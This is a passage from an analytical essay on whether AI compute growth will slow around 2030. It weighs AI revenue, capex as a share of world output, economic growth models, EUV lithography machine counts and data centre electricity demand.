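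Anthropic has already made commitments on this scale. Its amended prospectus lists about $900 billion of long-term purchase and lease commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half of that falls due through 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Alphabet lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that extend past 2031, as Rijo reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Contracts like these make a sudden stop in spending less likely, although a company in trouble could renegotiate or default.

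Revenue in 2026 is good evidence that useful AI can earn more than $100 billion a year, and it makes Nesov's 2028 system look more affordable than it did in 2025. It is much weaker evidence of transformative success, because $108 billion is about 1% of $10 trillion a year, which is itself a low figure for the labour market Nesov had in mind.

A higher ceiling on AI revenue would delay the slowdown only briefly. If revenue levelled off at $500 billion instead of $100 billion, and the cost of the leading system kept rising 2.35x a year, spending could rise for less than two more years before reaching the new limit. To prevent the slowdown, revenue would have to keep growing about as fast as spending.

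### Why revenue might not keep growing

Some customers may decide that AI isn't worth what it costs them. Companies will pay for a promising tool for a while, but if it doesn't raise their profits, they will eventually look for savings. Anthropic would be exposed because it has to pay for its compute even if its customers leave, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

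There is little sign so far that customers find the product useless. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, though some may be spending heavily on trials they will later cut.

Falling prices could hold back revenue even if AI use grows. Price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers. In October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what either company can charge. Epoch AI thinks that models such as DeepSeek's are not too far behind in quality and that demand for them may be surging. Anthropic estimates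 that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival labs that use Claude's answers to train their own, possibly cheaper, models.

So far, greater use has far outweighed lower prices. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose by $5.4 billion after the $600 million reduction. Costs have fallen too. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 without reducing its margins. But research is the largest part of Anthropic's compute bill, so a rival that can match this quality without paying for the original research could still undercut Anthropic.

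Revenue may also level off once AI has automated the tasks that are easiest to check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Software is unusually easy to check because a computer can run and test it, so developers can train models on millions of attempts with automatic feedback. Such feedback is harder to get for a business strategy or a legal negotiation, where the result may take years to appear and people may disagree about it. If AI improves much more slowly at this kind of work, revenue could grow very fast while companies automate programming, then flatten well below the trillions that continued growth in capex requires.

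Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is what one would expect early in such a levelling-off, but a compute shortage could also have caused it. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more than it had the compute to supply. It expects to receive the last of the capacity it is renting from SpaceXAI in December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If revenue growth keeps slowing in 2027 with that capacity in use, a compute shortage will be a much less convincing explanation.

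## Economic models in which AI growth pays for more compute

Spending on compute can't outgrow the world economy forever, even if AI revenue keeps rising. A stronger reply to the scaling-window argument is that AI will make the economy grow faster. That growth would pay for more compute, which would produce better AI and raise output again.

### How soon spending would reach a ceiling

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capex by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. Suppose total AI capex is $1 trillion in 2027 and grows at that rate, while world output grows 3% a year from about $115 trillion in 2026.

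| Year | AI capex, trillions of dollars | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 1.7 | 1.4% |
| 2029 | 2.9 | 2.3% |
| 2030 | 4.9 | 3.8% |
| 2031 | 8.4 | 6.3% |
| 2032 | 14.2 | 10.3% |

Capex passes 5% of world output in 2031 and 10% in 2032. Nobody knows how large a share it can reach, but at this pace the exact limit matters little, as with the limit on AI revenue, because raising it from 5% to 10% delays the slowdown by less than a year and a half.

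Once the share of world output spent on compute stops rising, spending can grow only as fast as output. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year, compute doubles annually only if spending, and therefore world output, grows 43% a year (2 / 1.4 ≈ 1.43). With ordinary economic growth of 3%, compute would grow 1.44x a year. If AI doubled economic growth to 6%, a historic change, compute would grow 1.48x a year. Even with 30% economic growth, the usual threshold for what writers on AI call explosive growth, compute would grow 1.82x a year.

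Spending growth could also slow before spending reaches the ceiling. If it fell from 70% to 43% after 2030, compute would still double each year, and capex would reach 10% of output in 2033, only one year later than without the slowdown.

### How much automation raises output

Growth models of AI usually divide work into tasks and calculate how output changes as AI takes over more of them. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses such a model to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

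If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can move to the other half and do twice as much of each, so output doubles as long as AI also doubles the work done on its half. AI can soon more than double that work, because it is easy to run more copies, but the tasks that only people can do then limit output. Under Davidson's best guess about the strength of this bottleneck, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would multiply output by at most eight. For 20% of tasks, the gain is between 1.25x and about 2x.

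These are one-off gains. If capex stays at a fixed share of output, automating 20% of tasks pays for between seven months and two years of annual doubling in compute, and automating half pays for two to six years. AI would have to keep automating new tasks to delay the slowdown further.

In Davidson's model, if AI automates nothing, growth in the effective compute of the largest training run tapers from about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to about 0.4 once that run's share of the world's chips stops rising. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. In the full model, closing that gap would take about 12 years with human investment alone. When AI also speeds up the economy and research, it takes about five years, and the median across simulations with varied assumptions is three.

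A richer economy accounts for only part of this speed-up. In the model, each extra percentage point of GDP growth adds one point to spending growth, so a rise in GDP growth from 3% to 7% adds only four points. AI also does research on software and chips, which makes both improve faster. Davidson's assumption about spending growth was probably too low. He assumed that world spending on computing power would double about every three years once people recognised AI's potential, based partly on how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime. Capex growing at 70% a year doubles in 16 months.

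### Spending before the growth arrives

Investors who expect AI to enlarge the economy can fund more compute before it does. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) shows how far such early investment could go. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, chips, hardware and software research, and other capital, aiming to give households the best possible consumption over time.

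The planner's choices affect the economy in four steps:

1. Spending on chips and research adds to the stock of effective compute, while depreciation removes 30% of the hardware each year.
2. Part of that compute goes into training. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in the largest training run lets AI do the same additional share of tasks, until it can do all of them.
3. The rest runs AI systems. Dividing the compute assigned to a task by the amount needed to match one person gives a number of "digital workers".
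4. People and digital workers perform the tasks, and their labour combines with capital and natural resources to produce output, which the planner divides again.

In the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), as in Davidson's, tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. With the default settings, the best choice in 2025 was to invest about $25 trillion in AI, or 24% of world output. They explain that the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year and full automation would capture much of that, so it is worth paying a lot to have it sooner. The model's planner takes the money from consumption and conventional investment, long before AI produces much.

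Epoch AI's own researchers don't believe the figure. In an article on how long AI infrastructure takes to build, Epoch AI writes that the model "dubiously" makes such an investment optimal. Potlogea and Ho call the model's default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 "far too aggressive to be plausible". They tried assuming that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and that investors face a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, these two changes reduce initial investment to about 15% of output, still more than 15 times the actual share in 2026.

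Some of the remaining gap comes from the structure of *GATE*. Its default planner knows that enough compute will automate every task and has no competitors. The model also doesn't distinguish office work from physical work, which would require robots too, or explicitly include the time and cost of expanding electricity supply. But it also leaves out progress in every technology except AI, which makes it too conservative.

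The model includes adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly, which matter a lot for this dispute. Epoch AI assumes that the cost of adding compute rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. With an exponent of 3 and the other parameter set to 1, both chosen here for illustration, expanding the compute stock by 10% in a year raises the cost per chip to 1.1 times normal. Doubling the stock in a year raises it to 2.3 times normal, and tripling the stock raises it to 4.3 times.

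Actual price rises have been smaller so far. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in 2026, while the world's compute was growing roughly threefold a year. Keeping up that growth could cost much more once chipmakers need new factories.

Not all growth models call for a huge initial investment either. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, and finds that the best share of output to invest in AI first falls and later rises. It falls because research becomes less rewarding as ideas get harder to find, and rises in the long run as the gains from automation slowly build up. In such an economy, the share would be lowest in the middle of the transition, so economic growth might not take over smoothly from the present boom as the source of funding for compute.

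### Investors who wait for returns

Investors without a planner's foresight will probably fund one expansion at a time, waiting to see what the resulting AI earns before deciding on the next. Epoch AI argues that this slows compute growth because each expansion takes longer than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. On the 2025 trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

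The length of the delay is uncertain, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in only 122 days. OpenAI's budget shows no sign of a delay yet. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2x a year, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that it would reach $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Investors in general have also moved some way towards the GATE planner's level of spending. Spending 10% of world output on AI would have required a roughly 50-fold increase in March 2025, but a little over tenfold by 2026.

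Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, accepts that AI could eventually cause explosive growth but thinks it will come too late to pay for more compute around 2030, because the acceleration "can only begin when AI systems have already broadly automated the economy". His median estimate was that AI able to do all remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave a 30% chance that it would arrive within ten.

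Erdil reached this estimate partly by extrapolating Nvidia's revenue to $20 trillion a year, roughly what the world pays people for work they could do remotely. At a constant exponential growth rate, revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years, but he expects a slowdown like the one after the dot-com boom. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his middle forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

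If AI capex followed the same pattern, starting from $1 trillion and 70% growth in 2027, it would reach $4 trillion in 2030, $8 trillion in 2032 and $16 trillion around 2035. Compute would grow about 1.9x a year between 2030 and 2032, and about 1.7x a year for the next three years. This path is close to what the objectors have in mind, and it comes from a sceptic's assumption about growth. Capex would still reach about 6% of world output in 2032 and pass 10% in the mid-2030s, which would require either very large AI revenue or investors willing to bet on it.

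Erdil's evidence for a slowdown has weakened since he wrote. He pointed out that Nvidia's revenue had risen by a constant amount each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was falling. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's AI sales were growing at a roughly steady 70% a year.

### Whether the reply is circular

80,000 Hours argues that growth in AI compute will slow around 2030 unless AI can replace researchers or pay for its own expansion. If only AI like that can raise the limit on spending, models in which AI-driven growth pays for more compute describe this exception and don't refute the argument.

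If each $1 trillion of steady capex requires $2.1 trillion of revenue, as assumed earlier, holding capex at the $4.9 trillion projected for 2030 requires about $10 trillion of revenue. Davidson estimates roughly the same yearly value for AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Capex could therefore stay near 4% of world output only if AI did about a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI companies kept nearly all the value.

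The newer growth models start from even more capable AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive within six years if AI automates all software research and only 5% of work in other sectors. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about an 80% chance that, after AI has taken over AI research, AI-driven chip production alone would sustain an acceleration in AI progress. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), growth levels off once AI has spread through the rest of the economy, unless AI can also do the work of producing more AI.

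Present AI systems don't seem to have reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raises the productivity of AI research by about 9%, while such acceleration would need 15%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the effect is getting stronger. The current investment boom isn't evidence that AI is speeding up growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that the boom has given exceptional support to demand but has added less to US GDP growth than the headline figures suggest, because the US imports much of the hardware. This growth also comes from building data centres, whereas the argument that AI growth will pay for more compute depends on growth from using them.

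Part of the reply isn't circular. Investors can raise AI's share of output because they expect a transformation, even before it begins. They are doing so now, but the share can't rise forever, and on the present trend it would reach 10% by 2032.

AI might also transform the economy without being AGI, by taking over a great deal of ordinary work while contributing little to research. Potlogea and Ho ran GATE with both of their corrections and the pessimistic assumption that workers can't switch to tasks AI hasn't automated. In that run, world output still grew 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak. With capex at a fixed share of output, compute would then grow about 1.57x a year, somewhat faster than the 1.44x that ordinary economic growth allows but well below 2x.

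This case requires AI to be worse at research than at most other cognitive work, and neither Davidson nor Erdil expects that. Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so AI that could do 20% of all tasks might already do 40% of research tasks. Erdil thinks research is about as hard to automate as remote work in general. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from writing software, which fits Davidson's view better. If either is right, AI that can speed up the economy this much will also be doing much of AI research, so the proponents' exception will already apply.

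## Counts of chip, packaging and memory capacity after 2030

Rising revenue or faster economic growth can pay for more compute only if factories can make the chips. The slowest parts of the chip industry take years to expand, and companies announce their expansion plans well in advance. Analysts can therefore estimate how many AI chips the world could make in 2030 and how fast output could grow after that.

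### The production chain

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in dozens of layers on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print most layers, but the finest ones need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes at commercial scale. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a wafer from TSMC's 3-nanometre process goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them with EUV. The nanometre figure names a generation of chipmaking, and smaller numbers are newer.

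An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside it. One stack of the newest type moves about 2.5 terabytes of data a second, nearly 20 times as much as ordinary memory could move across the same length of the processor's edge. With slower memory, much of the processor's computing power would sit idle. In the last step, called packaging, a plant mounts processors and memory stacks on a shared base. The main packaging method is TSMC's CoWoS, which Nvidia, Google and Amazon use.

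| Part of the chain | Main makers | Position in 2026 | Planned growth | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | About 65 machines, up from 44 in 2025 | About 85 in 2027, perhaps 110 or more in 2028 | A year or two within ASML's existing buildings |
| Processor wafers | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | AI fills around half of TSMC's most advanced capacity | More 3, 4 and 5 nm capacity, and a fast start for 2 nm | Two to three years for a new fab |
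| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Sold out for the year | Several very large fabs, with little effect before late 2027 or 2028 | About two years for a new fab |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | No longer the main bottleneck | Larger packages, with four processors instead of two | Less than for a fab |

The ASML figures come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Packaging was the most constrained part of the supply chain a few years ago, but Patel considers it much simpler than making the chips, and manufacturers have expanded it faster. Packaging could cause another shortage, but it probably won't determine the growth rate in the 2030s.

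Memory is a more serious problem. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new fabs for three or four years. Then AI models began to reason at length, which takes a lot of memory, and demand exceeded supply. Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of the largest technology companies' 2026 capex. For now, memory makers lack factory space more than machines, so Micron bought a Taiwanese fab that made older chips.

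Memory makers have told ASML that they are sold out for 2026 and expect the shortage to last beyond that year, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By October, ASML's largest customers expected demand for their chips to exceed supply until at least 2028. ASML has an interest in reporting strong demand, but its customers are spending money to meet it, and ASML expects its sales to memory makers to rise about 75% in 2026.

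### Capacity taken from phones and PCs

AI chips have very quickly taken over capacity from phones and PCs. In 2025, Apple used the vast majority of TSMC's 3 nm capacity. Apple is now moving to 2 nm, and Nvidia, which ordered early and promised not to cancel, is on course to get about 70% of 3 nm wafers in 2027. Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more chips in late 2025, it could get only 5–10% more for 2026.

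AI's rising share of leading-edge wafers will soon run out as a source of growth. Epoch AI puts recent growth in new chip compute at 2.5x a year. If chips improve by 30% a year and leading-edge wafer output grows by 25%, together these account for growth of only about 1.6x. AI's share of the wafers would then have to grow roughly 1.5x a year to supply the rest. At that pace, AI would go from using half of TSMC's most advanced capacity to all of it in less than two years.

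AI can still take some capacity from consumer devices after that. TSMC uses its 2 nm process only for mobile chips today, and AI chips will move to it later, as they did with 3 nm. Patel expects smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 500–600 million in 2027 as memory becomes more expensive. But most of that fall would be in the cheapest phones, which contain the least memory.

A wafer also yields only a quarter to a third as many bits of high-bandwidth memory as of ordinary memory. Consumer devices use a little over half of the world's memory. If they used half as much, the freed wafers would make high-bandwidth memory equal to only about 6–8% of today's total memory output in bits.

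### The EUV count

Patel expects ASML's machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029, once chipmakers have built enough factory space. His estimate of how many AI chips those machines could support has four steps:

1. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, measured by the power the servers draw, needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm processors, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm chips and 170,000 wafers of memory.
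2. At 20 EUV passes each, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips therefore needs about 3.5 machines for a year.
4. The world had 250–300 EUV machines at the start of 2026. If ASML adds 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and gradually more until it reaches 100 in 2030, there will be about 700. They could make chips for 200 gigawatts a year if all of them worked for AI.

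The industry is installing 20–30 gigawatts in 2026, so this ceiling allows a seven- to tenfold increase over four years, or 1.6–1.8x a year. Each gigawatt will also do more computing as chips improve. The ceiling is still too low to meet everyone's ambitions combined. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants 52 gigawatts a year by 2030 and Elon Musk wants 100, which together would take up three quarters of the total.

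By the same arithmetic, about 300 EUV machines could make chips for some 85 gigawatts a year, so the 20–30 gigawatts of 2026 would need only a quarter to a third of them. 80,000 Hours estimates a higher share, half of capacity, probably because its figure covers only TSMC's most advanced processes, while EUV machines also make older processors and memory. If the lower share is more accurate, AI can keep growing by taking capacity from other products for about another year.

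The least reliable number in the count is the average of 75 wafers an hour per machine. ASML rates its current model at 230 and its next one, due in early 2027, at 260. Older machines and layers that need a longer exposure than the rating assumes probably explain part of the gap, but the difference is threefold, so the figure could be far off. If the average machine processed 150 wafers an hour, the ceiling would be 400 gigawatts.

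If demand grows 1.7x a year, though, it would use up that extra capacity in about 16 months. An error in the assumed speed of the machines changes when the limit takes effect, but the growth rate afterwards depends on how many machines ASML adds relative to the number already in use.

Since Patel made his estimate, ASML has moved to expand faster than he expected. In July, ASML (2026) said it planned to add 30% to its capacity in 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. That would bring it to about 110 machines in 2028, whereas Patel had expected just over 100 by the end of the decade, even with "very aggressive" expansion. But he was right that machines would be scarce. In October, ASML said this expansion would still not fully meet demand and began looking for ways to make more. The 2028 increase is not yet a firm commitment, and by itself it would raise the 2030 ceiling only to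 about 215 gigawatts.

### Growth after 2030

Adding 100 machines to a base of 700 increases the total by 14%. If ASML kept making 100 a year, growth would fall to 12.5% the following year and 9% by 2035. The number of machines can keep growing at a steady rate only if ASML's output grows at that rate too.

The table starts with 275 machines at the end of 2025 and assumes that ASML makes 65, 85 and 110 in the next three years. The last column multiplies growth in the number of machines by a 30% annual improvement in chips.

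| ASML's output after 2028 | Growth in machines, 2029 | Growth in machines, 2031 | Growth in machines, 2035 | Growth in the compute of new chips, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 110 a year | 21% | 15% | 9% | 1.42x |
| Grows 10% a year, to 214 in 2035 | 23% | 19% | 15% | 1.49x |
| Grows 30% a year, to 690 in 2035 | 27% | 28% | 29% | 1.68x |

80,000 Hours expects chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029, which fits the first few years of the middle case, though that figure comes partly from Patel himself. Sustaining 20% growth would eventually require ASML's output to grow 20% a year, or somewhat less if machines also got faster. If the average machine became 5% faster each year, the growth rates in the last column would rise to about 1.5x, 1.6x and 1.8x.

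None of these cases reaches 2x a year, the rate at which the 2030s would resemble the 2020s. With chips improving 30% a year, doubling the compute of new chips each year requires 54% more wafers each year. ASML would have to add roughly 400 machines in 2031 to a base of about 755, nearly four times the number it is considering delivering in 2028. It would then have to increase its output by about half every year.

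### Ways round the limit

AI companies could easily pay more for EUV machines. The 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. Even if ASML tripled its prices, the data centre would cost only about 5% more. TSMC's budget also looks small beside AI spending. 80,000 Hours points out that TSMC has spent only $150 billion on capex in five years, less than Amazon plans to spend in 2026.

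Extra spending can't quickly produce many more machines, though. Each machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Patel thinks probably fewer than 1,000 people there do this work. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says "there is a bottleneck" because nobody has built capacity at this scale and speed before (Vels, 2026, *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*). ASML can fit both 30% increases into its existing buildings, but larger increases may need new space.

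Patel blames much of the slow expansion on the caution of suppliers who remember earlier booms that ended badly. This caution is easing because chipmakers are signing long contracts with their own customers and now want to reserve ASML machines for 2029 and 2030. Firm orders that far ahead give suppliers a reason to build factories and train people. Higher spending may therefore do little before 2029 but raise growth in the early 2030s, which is the best case for the objectors here. If ASML's output kept growing 30% a year, the compute of new chips would grow about 1.7x a year instead of about 1.5x.

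Faster machines add wafer capacity sooner. In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimates that delivering 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026 will add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries, because the average new machine will be faster. In a video interview, ASML (2026) also describes software upgrades that make installed machines more productive almost immediately. However, some of this gain will go into making more complex chips, because newer memory and processors need more EUV passes per wafer.

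New memory designs could reduce the number of EUV passes needed. Memory accounts for roughly 40% of the passes in Patel's count. Manufacturers hope to stack memory cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, which would produce far more bits per pass. If that halved the passes needed for memory, the same machines could support 25% more AI chips. This one-off gain would be worth about a year of growth and would require a large refit of memory fabs. The design step before vertical stacking probably won't help, because ASML doesn't expect it to reduce the number of EUV layers, according to Dolphin Research's summary of an ASML investor call.

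Chip designers could also run each square millimetre of silicon at twice the power, which Patel thinks might give 20% more performance per wafer. That too would be a one-off gain, and it would need more elaborate cooling.

Older fabs could also make AI chips. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, suggested using TSMC's 7 nm process. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, does about a third as many 16-bit operations a second as one of its Blackwell chips. Part of that gap comes from Blackwell's better design, which engineers could apply to the older process.

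Dylan Patel replied that this comparison makes old chips look too good, because large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack and about a tenth of that between racks. Older processes fit less computing power on each chip, so more data has to cross the slow links. On two Chinese models, Blackwell was about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the previous generation, although it had only two or three times the raw computing power.

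But Hopper and Blackwell come from the same manufacturing generation, as Patel notes, so the 20-fold gap is more evidence for the value of design and networking than for the value of newer fabs. He accepts that buyers might turn to 7 nm chips if desperate enough. Those chips would be a one-time addition of lower-quality supply, and companies would need more chips and more power to do the same work.

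China could eventually end ASML's monopoly, but probably too late to matter in the early 2030s. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of the country. The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate when China might produce chips commercially with its own machines. For EUV, one method starts from the 23 years between the beginning of organised development in 1997 and TSMC's first commercial 5 nm chips in 2020. The project dates the start of China's effort to between 2015 and 2021, so adding 23 years gives 2038–2044. The other method compares China's 2025 prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006–2008. Commercial 5 nm production followed those machines by 12–14 years, which gives 2037–2039 for China. For DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, the two methods give dates in the mid-2030s.

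ASML's history alone is a weak basis for a forecast. China already knows which approaches worked for ASML, has hired former ASML employees and has a state fund with $48 billion to invest. AI might also speed up the engineering. But Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to test domestic machines, and China's suppliers have less experience than ASML's.

Dylan Patel is more optimistic about DUV and expects China to make its own machines by 2030, perhaps around 100 a year. He also expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not in large numbers. ASML took more than a decade to go from working EUV machines to commercial production. In the late 2030s, 100 Chinese machines a year would add less than 10% a year to a world total of well over 1,000. They could matter a great deal to China without restoring the growth rates of the 2020s.

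New companies face similar delays. Musk wants to build a fab that produces a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. Patel thinks Musk could put up the building in a year or two but would struggle to develop the manufacturing process. Any new fab, including one from Intel or Samsung, would also compete for the same EUV machines. In the US, xLight is developing a new light source for EUV machines and Substrate is trying to build X-ray lithography machines, but Patel thinks a simple, easily scaled replacement is very unlikely by 2030.

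### How quickly growth would slow

How quickly growth slows depends mostly on how AI's share of wafers approaches its limit. In the example below, that share rises in smaller and smaller steps because the other customers still buying wafers are the ones most willing to pay for them. The example assumes that total wafer output grows 25% a year until 2030 and 20% a year after that, while chips improve 30% a year. The compute stock starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and no chips are retired.

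| Year | AI's share of leading-edge wafers | Growth in the compute of new chips | Growth in the compute stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 2.5x | 2.7x |
| 2027 | 70% | 2.3x | 2.4x |
| 2028 | 85% | 2.0x | 2.2x |
| 2029 | 95% | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 2030 | 95% | 1.6x | 1.8x |
| 2031 | 95% | 1.6x | 1.7x |
| 2032 | 95% | 1.6x | 1.6x |

If AI kept taking capacity at its recent pace until none was left, the growth of new chip compute would fall faster, from 2.5x in 2027 to 1.6x in 2029. The compute stock would still grow about 1.9x in 2029. The shares in the table are illustrative, but the overall pattern depends little on them. Even if ASML stopped expanding, chip output would continue to rise because its existing machines keep working.

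The limit on chipmaking therefore causes growth to taper from around 2027 or 2028 and settle at about 1.5x or 1.6x a year in the early 2030s. The objectors are right that this limit won't cause a sudden drop, but it supports the proponents' view of how low growth will go, unless ASML keeps expanding much faster than it has yet promised.

A stall would need a different cause, such as a war over Taiwan. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. 80,000 Hours thinks that an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's fabs and halt the supply of AI chips, and that resuming production in the United States might take a couple of years.

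## Measurements and projections of power for AI data centres

Even if factories make enough chips, data centres need enough electricity to run them. Gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which a site draws electricity or a plant can supply it. Terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy, the total amount drawn or supplied over a period. A data centre that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. Grid operators mostly use gigawatts because they need enough plants and lines to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year, while most statistics on electricity use are in terawatt-hours.

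### Present use and projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, publishes widely used projections. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres of all kinds used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a figure of 485 TWh for 2025 and projects that this will roughly double by 2030. The 2035 figures below come from the IEA's 2025 report, and the last column converts each total into average power.

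| Year | IEA case | Energy used, TWh | Average power, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Estimate | 415 | 47 |
| 2025 | Estimate | 485 | 55 |
| 2030 | Central | 950 | 108 |
| 2035 | Slow adoption and local bottlenecks | about 700 | 80 |
| 2035 | Central | about 1,200 | 137 |
| 2035 | Fast adoption and few bottlenecks | over 1,700 | over 194 |

In the IEA's central case, growth in power use falls from about 14% a year before 2030 to 5% a year afterwards. In its 2026 update, however, the IEA thinks shortages make faster growth less likely before 2030, and that use could be higher after that, once manufacturers have expanded.

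AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the IEA expects their use to triple by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts their total capacity at about 30 GW in late 2025, roughly New York State's peak demand. Dylan Patel estimates that over 70% of AI data centres are in the United States. Data centres of all kinds use 3–4% of US grid power, and he expects 10% by 2028. Among the largest sites, OpenAI's Abilene project is 1.2 GW, and Microsoft's Fairwater data centre will use more power than Los Angeles.

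The projections for 2030 already look low. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that AI data centres would use 1.2% of the world's electricity by then, or about 380 TWh. But if the industry installs 20–30 GW of AI servers in 2026, as Patel estimates, AI data centres will have about 60 GW of capacity by the end of the year. At 75% of full load, they would use about 400 TWh in 2027. The IEA bases its projections on industry forecasts of server shipments, so its numbers depend on expected chip supply as well as on electricity. Still, its forecast for 2025 was accurate, and some of the chips sold in 2026 may sit unused for months until power is available.

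### Power needs at the chip ceiling

Patel's count of lithography machines allows for up to 200 GW of new AI chips a year by 2030. That figure covers only the servers, and cooling and electrical losses add 20–30%. The world would therefore need to find about 250 GW of power for new chips every year, equal to a fifth of the United States' generating capacity of about 1,230 GW. At 75% load, one year's chips, including cooling and losses, would use about 1,640 TWh a year, almost as much as all the world's data centres would use in 2035 in the IEA's highest case.

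Power demand would grow more moderately in the earlier example, where AI gradually takes over most leading-edge wafers. If each wafer's chips keep drawing the same power, new AI chips would need about 25 GW in 2026 and 115 GW in 2030. Including cooling and losses, AI data centres worldwide would need about 460 GW by the end of 2030, with more than 300 GW of that in the United States if it kept its 70% share. At $50 billion per gigawatt, data centres for the new chips in 2030 would cost almost $6 trillion, so funding might limit growth before power does.

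In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Ho, Edelman and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case that US power won't hold AI back. They assume a much smaller need, 100 GW for US AI by 2030, which is above the 30–80 GW range they start from. They mention some forecasts as high as 250 GW but think those are less likely.

### Sources of new supply

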